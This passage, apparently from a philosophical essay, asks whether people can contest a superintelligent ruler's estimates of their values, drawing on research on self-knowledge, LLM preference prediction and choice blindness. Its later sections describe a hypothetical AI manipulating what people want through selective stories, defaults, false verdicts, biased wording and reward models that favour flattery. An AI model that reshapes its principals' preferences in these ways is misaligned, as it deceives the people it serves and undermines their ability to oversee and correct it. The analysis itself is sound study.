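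Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *Over-ruling P’s Strong Wishes in a Best Interests Decision* (2020) describes a hearing of this kind. LW, a woman who lacked capacity, was eager to speak to the judge because she believed he would let her go home. The observer had watched the judge in seven hearings and admired his commitment to listening. Even LW's own lawyer didn't support what she wanted. The judge heard her wishes and then banned M, the person she wanted to be with, from any further contact with her. He may have been right, but the hearing would have gone no worse for LW if nobody had listened to her.

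The ruler could make its hearings harder to fake by committing in advance. Before Mara speaks, it could publish its flood estimate and declare that she will stay if her attachment is 4 or more. If she then says 6, it would have to let her stay or show, by the agreed standard of proof, what misled her. It couldn't quietly raise the estimated harm later to cancel her answer.

Citizens could also count how often hearings changed a decision. A low count could mean that the hearings were a sham, or that the ruler read people well and made few mistakes to correct. The published thresholds would help to tell which. If people often gave answers that should have let them stay, and the ruler explained away nearly all of those answers, people would have a right to speak for their values in name only.

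## How well people and machines know what people want

How often Mara is wrong about herself matters on almost every view. If her word is evidence, her error rate determines how much weight the ruler should give her 6. If she has a right to speak for her own values, it determines how many mistakes the ruler must tolerate to respect that right. Psychologists have measured such errors since the 1970s, and computer scientists have more recently measured how well machines do at the same task. People do well on some questions about themselves and badly on others.

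### Why people chose what they chose

The best-known evidence against self-knowledge is an experiment described in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left, so position clearly mattered. No shopper mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly all said no.

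Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When someone asks why they did something, they look for a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. Mara might be doing this when she says she repaints the porch for her brother's sake.

Critics have long thought this goes too far. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stockings experiment have mistaken what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper could be right that she preferred the fourth pair and that its knit looked finer to her, without knowing why it looked finer. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports in *Protocol Analysis* (1984), especially those people give of their thoughts while still working on a problem.

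In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), Wilson accepted that people do have privileged access to the causes of responses that come from conscious thought, and that the 1977 article had been wrong about such cases. He still held that people can only infer the causes of their responses when those causes are unconscious.

The concession covers some of Mara's reasons. She spent a week thinking about whether to stay without her neighbours, so if she says she is staying to keep the place going, she is probably right. Painting the porch is more like choosing the stockings, since she may never have thought about why she does it. She couldn't easily tell the two cases apart by how sure she feels, because people will confidently explain even choices they never made.

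### What people will enjoy

Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings "affective forecasting". People are usually right about whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, particularly if they have had similar ones. They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2003) studied a situation close to Mara's. They asked students at a university that assigns housing by lottery how happy they would be in each house. A year later, students in houses they had dreaded were about as happy as students in houses they had hoped for. The students had thought too much about differences between the houses, such as location, and too little about their social lives, which turned out much the same everywhere.

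Mara may be making this mistake about the flat. But the students' friends could move with them or were never far away, whereas her brother would stay by the river. Her forecast could be better than the students' because she really would be without what she expects to miss.

If people forecast badly, someone else's experience may be a better guide. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, had 25 women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and a short profile. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with him. Those who saw the rating predicted better. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, and the result was the same. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) put the improvement at 30 to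 60%. Most people expected the photograph and profile to be more useful.

These were small experiments about brief events, and a photograph gives little information. Gilbert's explanation, quoted in National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, is that people mostly agree about what is pleasant. He says an alien who knew one human being's likes and dislikes would know a great deal about the whole species.

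A ruler that had asked a thousand people how they felt after leaving the riverbank would therefore have good grounds for doubting Mara if she said "I would be miserable in a flat". It would have weaker grounds for doubting that she values living beside her brother, because other people's ratings predict well where tastes are shared, and none of the thousand has her relationship with him. Whether she would enjoy the flat also doesn't settle what she values, since she could be cheerful there and still think she had given up something more important.

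### What relatives think a patient would want

When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test this by giving patients and relatives the same imaginary cases and comparing their answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other chosen representatives and 19,526 pairs of answers. The representatives predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time.

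Representatives chosen by the patients predicted their wishes no better than other representatives did. Having already discussed those wishes with the patient didn't help either, which is surprising and rather discouraging for anyone who hopes that explaining what they want will help others understand it.

Mill thought that people know their own feelings far better than anyone else can, and these results fit his view when the comparison is with other people. Mara's brother would probably misjudge her wishes fairly often, even after living next door to her for decades. But a ruler that judged her wishes much better than he does could still know her less well than she knows herself.

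### How machines compare with people's own answers

Machines have outperformed friends and colleagues at the narrow task of predicting a person's scores on a personality test. Wu Youyou and colleagues (2015) studied 86,220 people who had taken a 100-question test and shared with the researchers which Facebook pages they had "liked". A fairly simple statistical model predicted their scores from the likes with a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means that predictions and scores are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Friends who filled in a short questionnaire about them achieved 0.49. With about 300 likes, the model was as accurate as the average spouse.

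Personality is a long way from values, though. Two equally conscientious people can disagree about whether a family house is worth a flood.

Language models made it possible to predict people's answers to almost any question. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives for two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. A model then used what each participant had said to predict the survey answers that the researchers had withheld from it.

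Two weeks later, the participants retook the survey and gave the same answers 79.5% of the time. Researchers use this test-retest rate as a benchmark because people don't perfectly match even their own earlier answers.

In the 2026 version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, predictions based on the interview were right 69.4% of the time. Adding the person's other survey answers raised this to 72.8%. A smaller model that the researchers had also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%.

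People often report such results as a share of the test-retest rate. By that measure, the original 2024 version scored 85%, and the new one about 87% with interviews alone and 92% with surveys added. The comparison is rough, but better models seem to have helped less than better information about the person.

Much of the 92% score requires no knowledge of the individual. A machine that always gave the most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time, which is already 75% of the rate at which people match their own answers on a retest. That retest rate is 20.2 percentage points above the machine's, and the interview and surveys together close 13.5 points of the gap, or about two thirds.

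In games where money was at stake, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger, the simulations did no better than guessing the average choice for everybody. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulation had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for guessing the average. People's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people say they value without showing how they act on it when something is at stake.

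### Knowing the crowd and knowing Mara

A "digital twin" is a model of one person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built from more than 500 answers per person reached 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the test-retest benchmark. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested these twins on new material. They ran 19 studies with 1,784 of the same people and measured 164 attitudes and choices, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

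The twins scored 74.8% on a measure of how close their predictions came to people's answers. A model given only demographic facts such as age, income and politics scored 74.6%, and a model given no information about the person scored 73.4%. The correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' answers was about 0.20, so the twins were poor at predicting who would like something more than others would. They were also less accurate about people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Park and colleagues found smaller gaps by education and income when a model was given people's interviews and survey answers than when it was given only demographic facts.

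If people in Mara's valley rate their attachment to their homes at 3 on average, and most answers are close to that, a model that predicts 3 for everyone will look accurate even though it can't tell one person from another. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, argue that much of the reported accuracy in this field is of this sort. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's predictions.

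Ahn and colleagues also asked how much of what the models miss could be known. Some people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. The study found that 61.2% of the variation in how individuals differed from the average answer was stable, and the rest was noise. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions. For example, a person might like jazz and hate coriander more than most people do, and nothing about her general character would predict both. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer recovered 58%.

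Better models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had not closed this gap in the tests that Ahn and colleagues examined. Training two models on people's answers made them worse at the task. Park and colleagues report better results with Claude Opus 5.5. When given both a person's interview and her survey answers, the model agreed with her 73% of the time and with a version of itself that knew nothing about her 64% of the time, so it was doing more than describing a typical American.

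The study closest to a values challenge also has the most discouraging results for machines. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), an AI interviewed 46 adults about themselves for an hour. The participants then answered 25 everyday dilemmas that set one value or obligation against another and had no correct answer. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of their answers correctly when given the full interview and 39.2% when given no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer scored 40.7%.

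Su and colleagues then looked for the cause. For 85% of the wrong predictions on multiple-choice dilemmas, a second AI found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. Where it did find relevant remarks, the choice they pointed to matched the person's real answer less often than the most common answer did. The interviews made the model much better at guessing people's personality types, but they didn't show how people would decide.

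This was a small study, and a better set of questions might have done more, as *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) suggests. In that paper, showing language models 20 of a person's own decisions about which patient should receive a kidney hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. The 20 decisions contained information that the language models failed to use, since a small statistical model fitted separately to each person's answers was right 82.4% of the time, or 76.1% when the answers could include indecision.

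Machines seem to predict people well when they have been told something close to the answer. Ahn and colleagues found that the models picked up far more of people's individual views on policies than on other subjects. In Park's study, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

If the ruler understood people no better than these machines do, it should trust Mara's figure far more than its own. But the 61.2% weakens her case in the long run, because most of what today's models miss about people is consistent enough for a more capable machine to detect. A superintelligent ruler would also have thirty years of Mara's letters, many of them about the house, while GPT-5 had only an hour of typed answers.

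### Predicting patients' wishes

Medicine could be the first field to use such predictions for serious decisions. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their best model was right 70.6% of the time. All three of their models, including one that used only demographic data, were more accurate than the participants' own partners.

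Other teams are building predictors that learn from one patient's own words or choices. The National University of Singapore's medical school reports 86.7% agreement between an early prototype and its users on its web page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, but gives no sample size. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, found that GPT-4 predicted 70.5% of treatment choices for 50 patients after seeing 28 of each patient's other choices. In their newer test, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, GPT-4 saw five earlier choices by each of 605 kidney patients and predicted a sixth correctly 80.0% of the time.

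All of those patients were synthetic. The researchers generated them from real patients' answers, and in the kidney test they drew each one's preferences from a statistical model. GPT-4 was therefore recovering a pattern generated by a formula, and real people's preferences may be less orderly. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

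Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects to personalised predictors in principle. If a patient's messages and records contain good evidence of what she wanted, people can read it themselves. Otherwise, the predictor relies on what similar people want and presents it as her own view. Su's interviews look like an example of the second problem. The first part of the argument is weaker against a superintelligent ruler, which might find a faint pattern in thirty years of letters that no person could.

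### Why agreement with self-reports is a poor test

Nearly all of these studies count a machine as right when it matches what the person says or chooses. If Mara says 6 and the ruler says 3, such a study counts the ruler as wrong, even if Mara is deceiving herself. It can show that the ruler knows Mara badly, but not that the ruler is right and she is wrong.

The test-retest rate doesn't solve this, though it reveals one kind of error. In a survey of yes-or-no questions, people may have settled attitudes but sometimes misread a question or tick the wrong box. If these slips are random and people give the same answer twice 80% of the time, each answer is right about 89% of the time, because 0.89² + 0.11² is roughly 0.8. A machine that always predicted the true attitude would therefore match 89% of their answers, while people match their own earlier answers only 80% of the time.

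A machine could therefore score above the benchmark, which would show that it predicts people better than their own earlier answers do. None of the simulations in Park's study did so on the survey, on personality or in the games.

Checking whether a person's answers agree with one another won't catch a mistake she makes every time. Suppose Mara always says 6 because she turned down two good offers for the house and needs to believe that it was worth it, when the correct answer is 3. If machines are scored on matching her answers, one that says 6 gets full marks and one that works out 3 gets none. Carruthers thinks much self-interpretation goes wrong in this way. If so, training a ruler to match people's reports would teach it their mistakes.

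Predictions of what patients want are harder to check when the patients can no longer decide for themselves. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) give four reasons why nobody can fully check them: there may be no record of what the patient wanted, she can't answer now, she may die without recovering, and if she does recover, her illness may have changed her views. They propose comparing relatives' and machines' predictions for people who can still answer, including, where possible, people close to losing capacity. Critics and defenders of these predictors agree that nobody can be certain the predictions are right. Mara is easier to study because she can answer now, next month and after she moves.

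### Tests that could show a person to be wrong

Before anyone moves, she and the ruler could each write down how satisfied they expect her to be in two years. Someone could then test both forecasts against the satisfaction she reports at that time. This still relies on self-report, but people report a present feeling more reliably than they forecast a future one. Gilbert's speed-dating study tested forecasts this way, so those women's forecasts really were wrong.

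Mara's later satisfaction is an incomplete test of her choice, because she will live only one of the two lives. Assigning people to options at random makes it possible to compare the outcomes between groups, as the housing lottery did. The economist Steven Levitt used coin tosses for this in *Heads or Tails* (2021). People who couldn't decide whether to make a big change, such as leaving a job, tossed a coin on his website more than 20,000 times in total. Six months later, people whose toss favored change were happier on average than people whose toss favored carrying on as before.

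This suggests that undecided people are too reluctant to change their lives, and a ruler could fairly mention it to someone who was torn about leaving her house. But the participants volunteered, many didn't answer the later surveys, and Mara isn't undecided. If she moved and was satisfied, that alone wouldn't show that she had been mistaken about her values, since people get used to things. It would be better to ask her after two years both whether she is content and whether she would still rather have stayed.

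Stability is another check. If Mara says 6 in March, 2 in June and 5 in September, the ruler has reason to doubt any single answer. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a review of research on end-of-life care found that most patients' treatment preferences were stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. A change isn't necessarily an error, because people learn things and reconsider, and someone can also give the same wrong answer every time.

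The ruler could also test whether people move toward its view when they think harder. It would seal its estimate so that it couldn't influence anyone, then let citizens reflect on their answers for a month with a friend or an adviser who hadn't seen it. If people who started at 6 repeatedly ended near the ruler's 3, that would be evidence that the ruler had seen something they had missed. If they stayed at 6 or moved to 8, that would be evidence against the ruler's estimate. An agentialist would add that some of them had made up their minds during the month, in which case the ruler had predicted their decisions rather than found an error in their first answers.

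In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) look for mistakes where people seem to contradict themselves. They used a survey in which 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six energy policies for a Dutch municipality, and 876 explained at least one of their choices. A participant's choice and explanation might suggest different values, for example if she supports a policy that appeals mainly to people who care about the environment but mentions only that it would save money.

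Under their method, an AI would ask such a person what she meant. If the AI had misread her explanation, she could correct the AI. If she really had contradicted herself, she could change her choice or add a reason. The researchers found that estimates of people's values came closer to human evaluators' estimates when the method took account of such conflicts and gave stated reasons priority over choices.

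Their method for picking whom to ask first did about as well as standard ones. They tested it with labels that people had already attached to the survey answers, so they didn't go back to any citizens. Still, the idea suits Mara's hearing. The ruler sees her repaint the porch every spring and hears her say that she is staying for her brother. It should ask her about this rather than assume that her repainting reveals more than her words, or the reverse.

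People in the stocking study gave wrong reasons for their choices, which casts doubt on a method that gives priority to stated reasons. But Liscio and colleagues assume that people deliberated before choosing, and Wilson came to think that people do know their own reasons in such cases. The method would be less trustworthy for habits and snap judgements.

### What a values challenge asks people to know

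The evidence favours people most when they report something present, conscious and simple, such as "I want to stay." None of these studies shows a machine doing better than the person on such a question, but most of them measured accuracy in a way that made such a result almost impossible. People are much less reliable about why they formed a habit or how they will feel in two years.

People are also bad at saying how strongly they want something. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy various items at a price made from the last two digits of their social security numbers, and then the most they would pay. Students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest offered $16. Nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a simpler device, whatever their digits,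 so they knew which they preferred but had little idea by how much. Later attempts to repeat the experiment have mostly found that the digits had a smaller effect.

Mara's main challenge is that her attachment is 6 and not 3, but people are poor at reporting how strongly they value something. She is more likely to be right if she objects that the ruler has mistaken what she cares about now. Her explanation of why she has painted the porch for twenty years may be wrong, like the explanations people gave for choosing their stockings. And if she says the flat would make her miserable, a stranger who lives there may know better.

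The ruler could avoid much of this problem by asking her whether she would rather leave or stay and bear the expected flood loss of 4. Its decision depends on that preference, not on whether her attachment is 6 or 5, and people can usually report which of two options they prefer. It could describe the damage and the odds in plain terms, then ask again with the risk a little higher or lower to see where her answer changes. Her answer would still depend partly on how well she can imagine each option. She has never lived in a flat, but she has scrubbed the mud off her walls after every flood and knows better than most people what staying involves.

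## Changing what people want instead of refuting them

Suppose the ruler asks Mara whether she would rather leave or stay and bear the expected flood loss, and she says she would rather stay. People usually answer this kind of question well, so suppose too that she is right and the ruler knows it. The ruler can't refute her, but it may be able to arrange things so that by next spring she would rather leave, and then ask her again.

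None of the protections described so far would stop this. If Mara's word is evidence, her new answer is good evidence of her new preference. If she has a right to speak for her own values, she uses it when she says she wants the flat, and under Doyle's rule the ruler would have to believe her. By spring the ruler would be right about what she wants, so protections against its misjudging her would not help.

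A ruler could do this and still mean well. It might think she would be happier wanting something she can safely have. Or it might aim to have satisfied citizens, and find it easier to change what some of them want than to provide it.

### Choosing what people see

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) imagines Alice, who opens a social media site and sees photo after photo of her friends at parties. She becomes dissatisfied with her quiet evenings at home. Then an advertisement for concert tickets appears, and she buys two. The site's owners had trained its algorithm to keep people looking and clicking, and it had learned that people like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photos.

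The ruler could treat Mara the same way without telling her anything false. It could make sure she hears about every drowning in the valley, and that the most contented people in the new flats keep inviting her to lunch. Challenging the facts would be useless, because every story would be true. She would need to know which stories the ruler had left out.

### Wording and defaults

The ruler could also change how it presents the choice. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) discusses employers who enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out. This tends to put more people in the pension, partly because some never look at the form. Staff can opt out only by spending time on the paperwork. The ruler could similarly write to tell Mara that she will move on 1 May unless she returns a twelve-page form.

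A default mainly changes what people do, but it can also change what they want, because people tend to prefer what they have chosen, as Bloom and Paul mentioned. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman) confirmed this tendency by pooling experiments designed to avoid a flaw in older research. If Mara lets the date pass and later thinks of the move as her own choice, she may like the flat more.

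Koralus thinks such effects are less common than popular books suggest, and cites an analysis that found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. But a ruler might do better than the researchers, because it could look for a wording that works on Mara in particular rather than on people in general.

### Telling people what they really want

The ruler might tell Mara that she doesn't care about the house as much as she thinks. Olson, Cyr and colleagues (2022), in *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic*, tested how people respond to being told this kind of thing. They led 59 participants to believe that a machine with a fake brain scanner, supposedly using AI, could read their minds. The researchers used magicians' tricks to make the machine seem to guess people's preferences and catch their errors. According to *People thought an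 AI was brilliantly analyzing their personalities* (2023), many participants laughed or called it "cool".

The machine then gave each participant a positive or negative verdict on their brain's attitude to charity. The researchers had assigned these verdicts at random. About 80% of participants came up with reasons why their verdict made sense, and their stated attitudes moved towards it. The amounts they donated did not change.

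The missing effect on donations suggests that the verdicts changed how people described themselves more than it changed their motives. Mara would still be at risk, because a hearing depends on how she describes herself. If the ruler announces that her attachment to the house is 3, she can easily find evidence for it, since she swears at the house after every flood and skipped painting the porch last spring. The ruler would also have a real record of being right about people, whereas the machine had only magic tricks. The ruler might sincerely report a wrong estimate and make it come true by reporting it.

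### Defending a choice they never made

People will also give reasons for a preference they never expressed. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials (13%). The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes every swap they later claimed to have noticed. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked very different.

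The researchers called this "choice blindness". Participants explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had turned down, such as a feature the chosen face lacked.

The trick also works on politics, which matters more to people than a choice between two strangers' faces. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) secretly altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish general election, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. In *Depolarizing American voters*, similar false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for the moment.

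In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people in Sweden how far they agreed with 12 political statements, for example that the state should take over the running of schools. A tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. Participants went over their answers with an experimenter and could change any that looked wrong, but they let 52% of the altered ones stand. When they answered the same questions a week later, 41% of the altered answers they had let stand were on the opposite side from their original answer, compared with 12% of unaltered answers.

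That comparison overstates the effect, because participants had been less sure of the answers they did not correct. Across all altered answers, including those that people corrected, the average shift was about 13 points on a 100-point scale a few minutes later and about 5 points after a week. Even 5 points is a lot, given that the trick offered participants no arguments.

Half the participants only had to confirm their answers, while the other half also had to explain them. When people let an altered answer stand, the shift was nearly 10 points larger if they had also explained it. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 232 people. So if the ruler asked Mara to explain a preference she didn't have, explaining it might help lead her to adopt it.

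People were most likely to correct an altered answer when their original view was both extreme and confident, which should protect Mara's wish to stay. It would protect her less on opinions she has hardly thought about, and most people have many of those. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that altering answers didn't change how Argentines intended to vote, although it had changed voting intentions in the earlier Swedish study. The Argentine participants also had less confidence in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

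Perhaps many people notice the swap but don't like to say so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments in which 64 people chose between pictures while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Their pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they objected, and they often failed to report swaps they had noticed. This casts doubt on the claim that people are blind to their own choices. But reluctance to speak up explains the Swedish results less well, because those participants had a button for changing their answers, and someone who had kept quiet out of politeness would have had little reason to give the altered opinion again a week later.

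In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers, as companies do when they train AI on human ratings, and then sometimes swapped their choice for the other answer. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. Wu points out that a company records only the rating, so a person who notices a swap and says nothing leaves the same false record as one who doesn't notice. When Wu trained models on ratings with some labels reversed, the usual accuracy score hardly changed, even when enough labels were wrong to halve the strength of what the models had learned. People who trained an AI ruler on such ratings could therefore teach it preferences that nobody had, without noticing.

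### Help with the wording

Many citizens would want help writing their objections, and the ruler would be the best writer available. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest words favouring one side. These participants' posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

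Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with 2,582 people and several political subjects. Most participants didn't notice the suggestions were biased, and warning them before or after they wrote didn't remove the effect. Both studies measured opinions soon after the writing, so they don't show that the change lasts or that it extends to feelings as deep as Mara's for her home. But if she dictates "I love this place" and the ruler suggests "I have happy memories of this place", she may accept the phrase because it sounds better and then half believe it.

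### Getting used to what there is

The ruler could also leave Mara's mind alone and change her options. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences like the fox's adaptive, meaning that people come to want only what they can get, without noticing the change. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, which he thought could be a free person's choice.

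The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thought that adaptive preferences make people's stated wants a poor guide for governments. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for decades. Women there earned less than men and couldn't be promoted, but Jayamma didn't seem to see this as a problem. A government that gave people only what they asked for would give the least to people who had learned not to expect more. Nussbaum proposed that governments instead secure certain basic opportunities for everyone, including bodily health and some control over their surroundings.

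The ruler could use this idea against Mara by saying that her family could never afford to live anywhere dry, and that she learned to love the river because she was stuck beside it. She can fairly answer that she could have left, since she has turned down two good offers for the house. But if the ruler moves her and demolishes the house, there will be better reason to suspect any love she develops for the flat.

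### Content a year later

Suppose the ruler moves her against her will. A year later she has made friends in the building and taken up furniture-making. She now rates her attachment to the old house at 2 and says she is glad the ruler ignored her. The ruler could understandably feel vindicated.

If she had said "I would be miserable in a flat", her contentment shows that she was wrong. But her challenge was that she valued the house at 6, which may have been true. In that case, the ruler would have overridden a correct statement and changed what she valued afterwards. Similarly, parents who force a woman to marry have still forced her, even if she comes to love her husband.

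Her gratitude also doesn't show that the ruler chose the better life for her. If she had stayed, she might now be thanking it for letting her stay. When people are glad about almost anything that happens to them, their gladness is weak evidence about whether something else would have been better.

The ruler has a more serious argument, based on a distinction from the philosopher David Brink. Karlan's *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making* quotes Brink as saying that authenticity means acting on the ideals one holds at the time, whereas prudence means also taking account of ideals one will hold later. Mara may be authentic but imprudent in insisting on her present attachment. People think it wise, for example, for a twenty-year-old to save for an old age she can't yet care about.

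However, the twenty-year-old will grow old whatever anyone does, but Mara will stop caring about the house only if the ruler moves her. Even if prudence requires her to plan for the person she will become, it doesn't require her to become whoever would be easiest to please.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

An AI that tries to satisfy people whose preferences it can change needs to know which of their preferences to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard methods of training AI treat what a person wants as fixed. In the paper's model, a person's state of mind determines how they score the AI's actions, and those actions can change their state of mind.

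Their simplest example is Bob. Each day an AI either shows him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or leaves him alone, in which case he is his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores a day of conspiracy theories at −100. Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it at +100. If a day of being left alone counts as 0 for ordinary Bob, ten days add up like this:

| Whose scores count | Conspiracy theories for ten days | Leaving Bob alone |
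|---|---|---|
| Bob's on each day | −100 + (9 × 100) = 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | 0 |

An AI that goes by what Bob wants at each moment does best by making him a conspiracy theorist, even though that standard sounds respectful. He objects on the first day, but from the third day onwards his accumulated enjoyment outweighs his objection. A system that recommends videos to maximize clicks over time has much the same goal.

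Going by what he wants at the end is worse, because his objection on the first day no longer counts. The AI would convert him even if it had only one day. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this, since people rate an answer after it has affected them, which may reward flattery.

Serving Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out as an ordinary person. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first studied him, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories for ever, and would turn him back if he stopped believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". Serving initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and an AI that served his original ambition would push him into it and keep him there.

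The three rules disagree about Mara in the same way. She wants the house at the start but prefers the flat by the end. Judged day by day, the move comes out well because she has a few bad months followed by many contented years, and it looks better the further ahead the ruler plans.

Understanding her more accurately wouldn't help the ruler choose. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the AI already knows what the person would want in every state of mind, and exactly how its actions would change her. They compared eight possible goals for it, and each either allowed influence that people might well not want or made the AI so cautious that it often did nothing. Scores alone can't identify bad influence either, because Bob's could equally describe a boy who hates his first piano lesson and later loves to play.

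### Every preference has a cause

The ruler might answer that this standard is impossible to meet. Mara's love of the house already has causes she was never asked to approve, including her grandmother, the smell of the river and the lack of a bus to the city. If the ruler stands back, her neighbours and the people who sell flood insurance will influence her instead, and they may care less about her than it does.

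The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument about governments. Every form has some default and every choice has some wording, so Sunstein thinks objecting to influence in general is pointless. Koralus replies that this treats whatever happens to shape a choice as if somebody had designed it. The streets of many old towns developed gradually, and calling that urban planning is not very useful. Koralus also argues that a government has to distinguish between doing something and letting it happen, because a liberal government must leave alone many things it could stop.

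The ruler is right that it can't avoid influencing people, since where it puts roads, schools and flood walls will affect what they grow up to love. That doesn't make all influence equally acceptable. Graff describes a proposal by Jessica Pepp and colleagues that something counts as manipulation only if it happens partly because it tends to influence people in the way it does. Mara's grandmother baked bread in that kitchen because the family needed it, whereas the ruler would arrange the lunches because they would weaken Mara's attachment.

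This distinction is useful, but it would be harder to apply to a superintelligence. The grandmother had no idea what her baking would do to Mara, whereas the ruler would foresee how every road and school would change people, so it could never say it didn't know. A practical version of the distinction would forbid the ruler to count a change in people's preferences as a reason for a policy. It could build the flats because they are dry, but not because people who live in them stop asking for houses by the river.

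Carroll and colleagues examine a somewhat similar goal, which judges the AI's actions by the preferences the person would have developed if the AI had done nothing. They object that this gives up on helping people become better than they would have been anyway. The goal would also be hard to apply to a ruler that runs the schools and allots the land, because nobody could say what Mara would have wanted if the ruler had done nothing.

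### Tests for a fair change

Some changes in what people want are fine. If Mara's brother takes her to see the flat and she comes to want it because of the view, nobody has wronged her. Citizens would need a way to tell such changes from the ones they should fear.

The obvious test is whether the ruler influences people openly. Graff mentions an influential definition of manipulation as hidden influence, and Sunstein says that officials owe citizens transparency. Under this test, the ruler would have to tell Mara that it was arranging the lunches to make her like the flats. She could then refuse to go, which is valuable. But Williams-Ceci's participants were influenced despite the warnings, and people buy things because of advertisements even when they know they are advertisements. A ruler that influenced everyone in thousands of small ways would also have to publish a list too long for anyone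 to read.

Another possible test is to accept only changes that come about through reasons. Graff holds that people govern themselves when they can act for good reasons and those reasons fit their wider commitments and plans. If Mara gives up the house because her neighbours are leaving and she had valued their company, the change meets both conditions. But it is hard to tell from outside which reasons produced a change. Strandberg's participants had reasons for opinions that a tablet had given them, and explaining those reasons made the opinions last. This test would also exclude some welcome changes, since people often come to love a place by living there rather than through argument.

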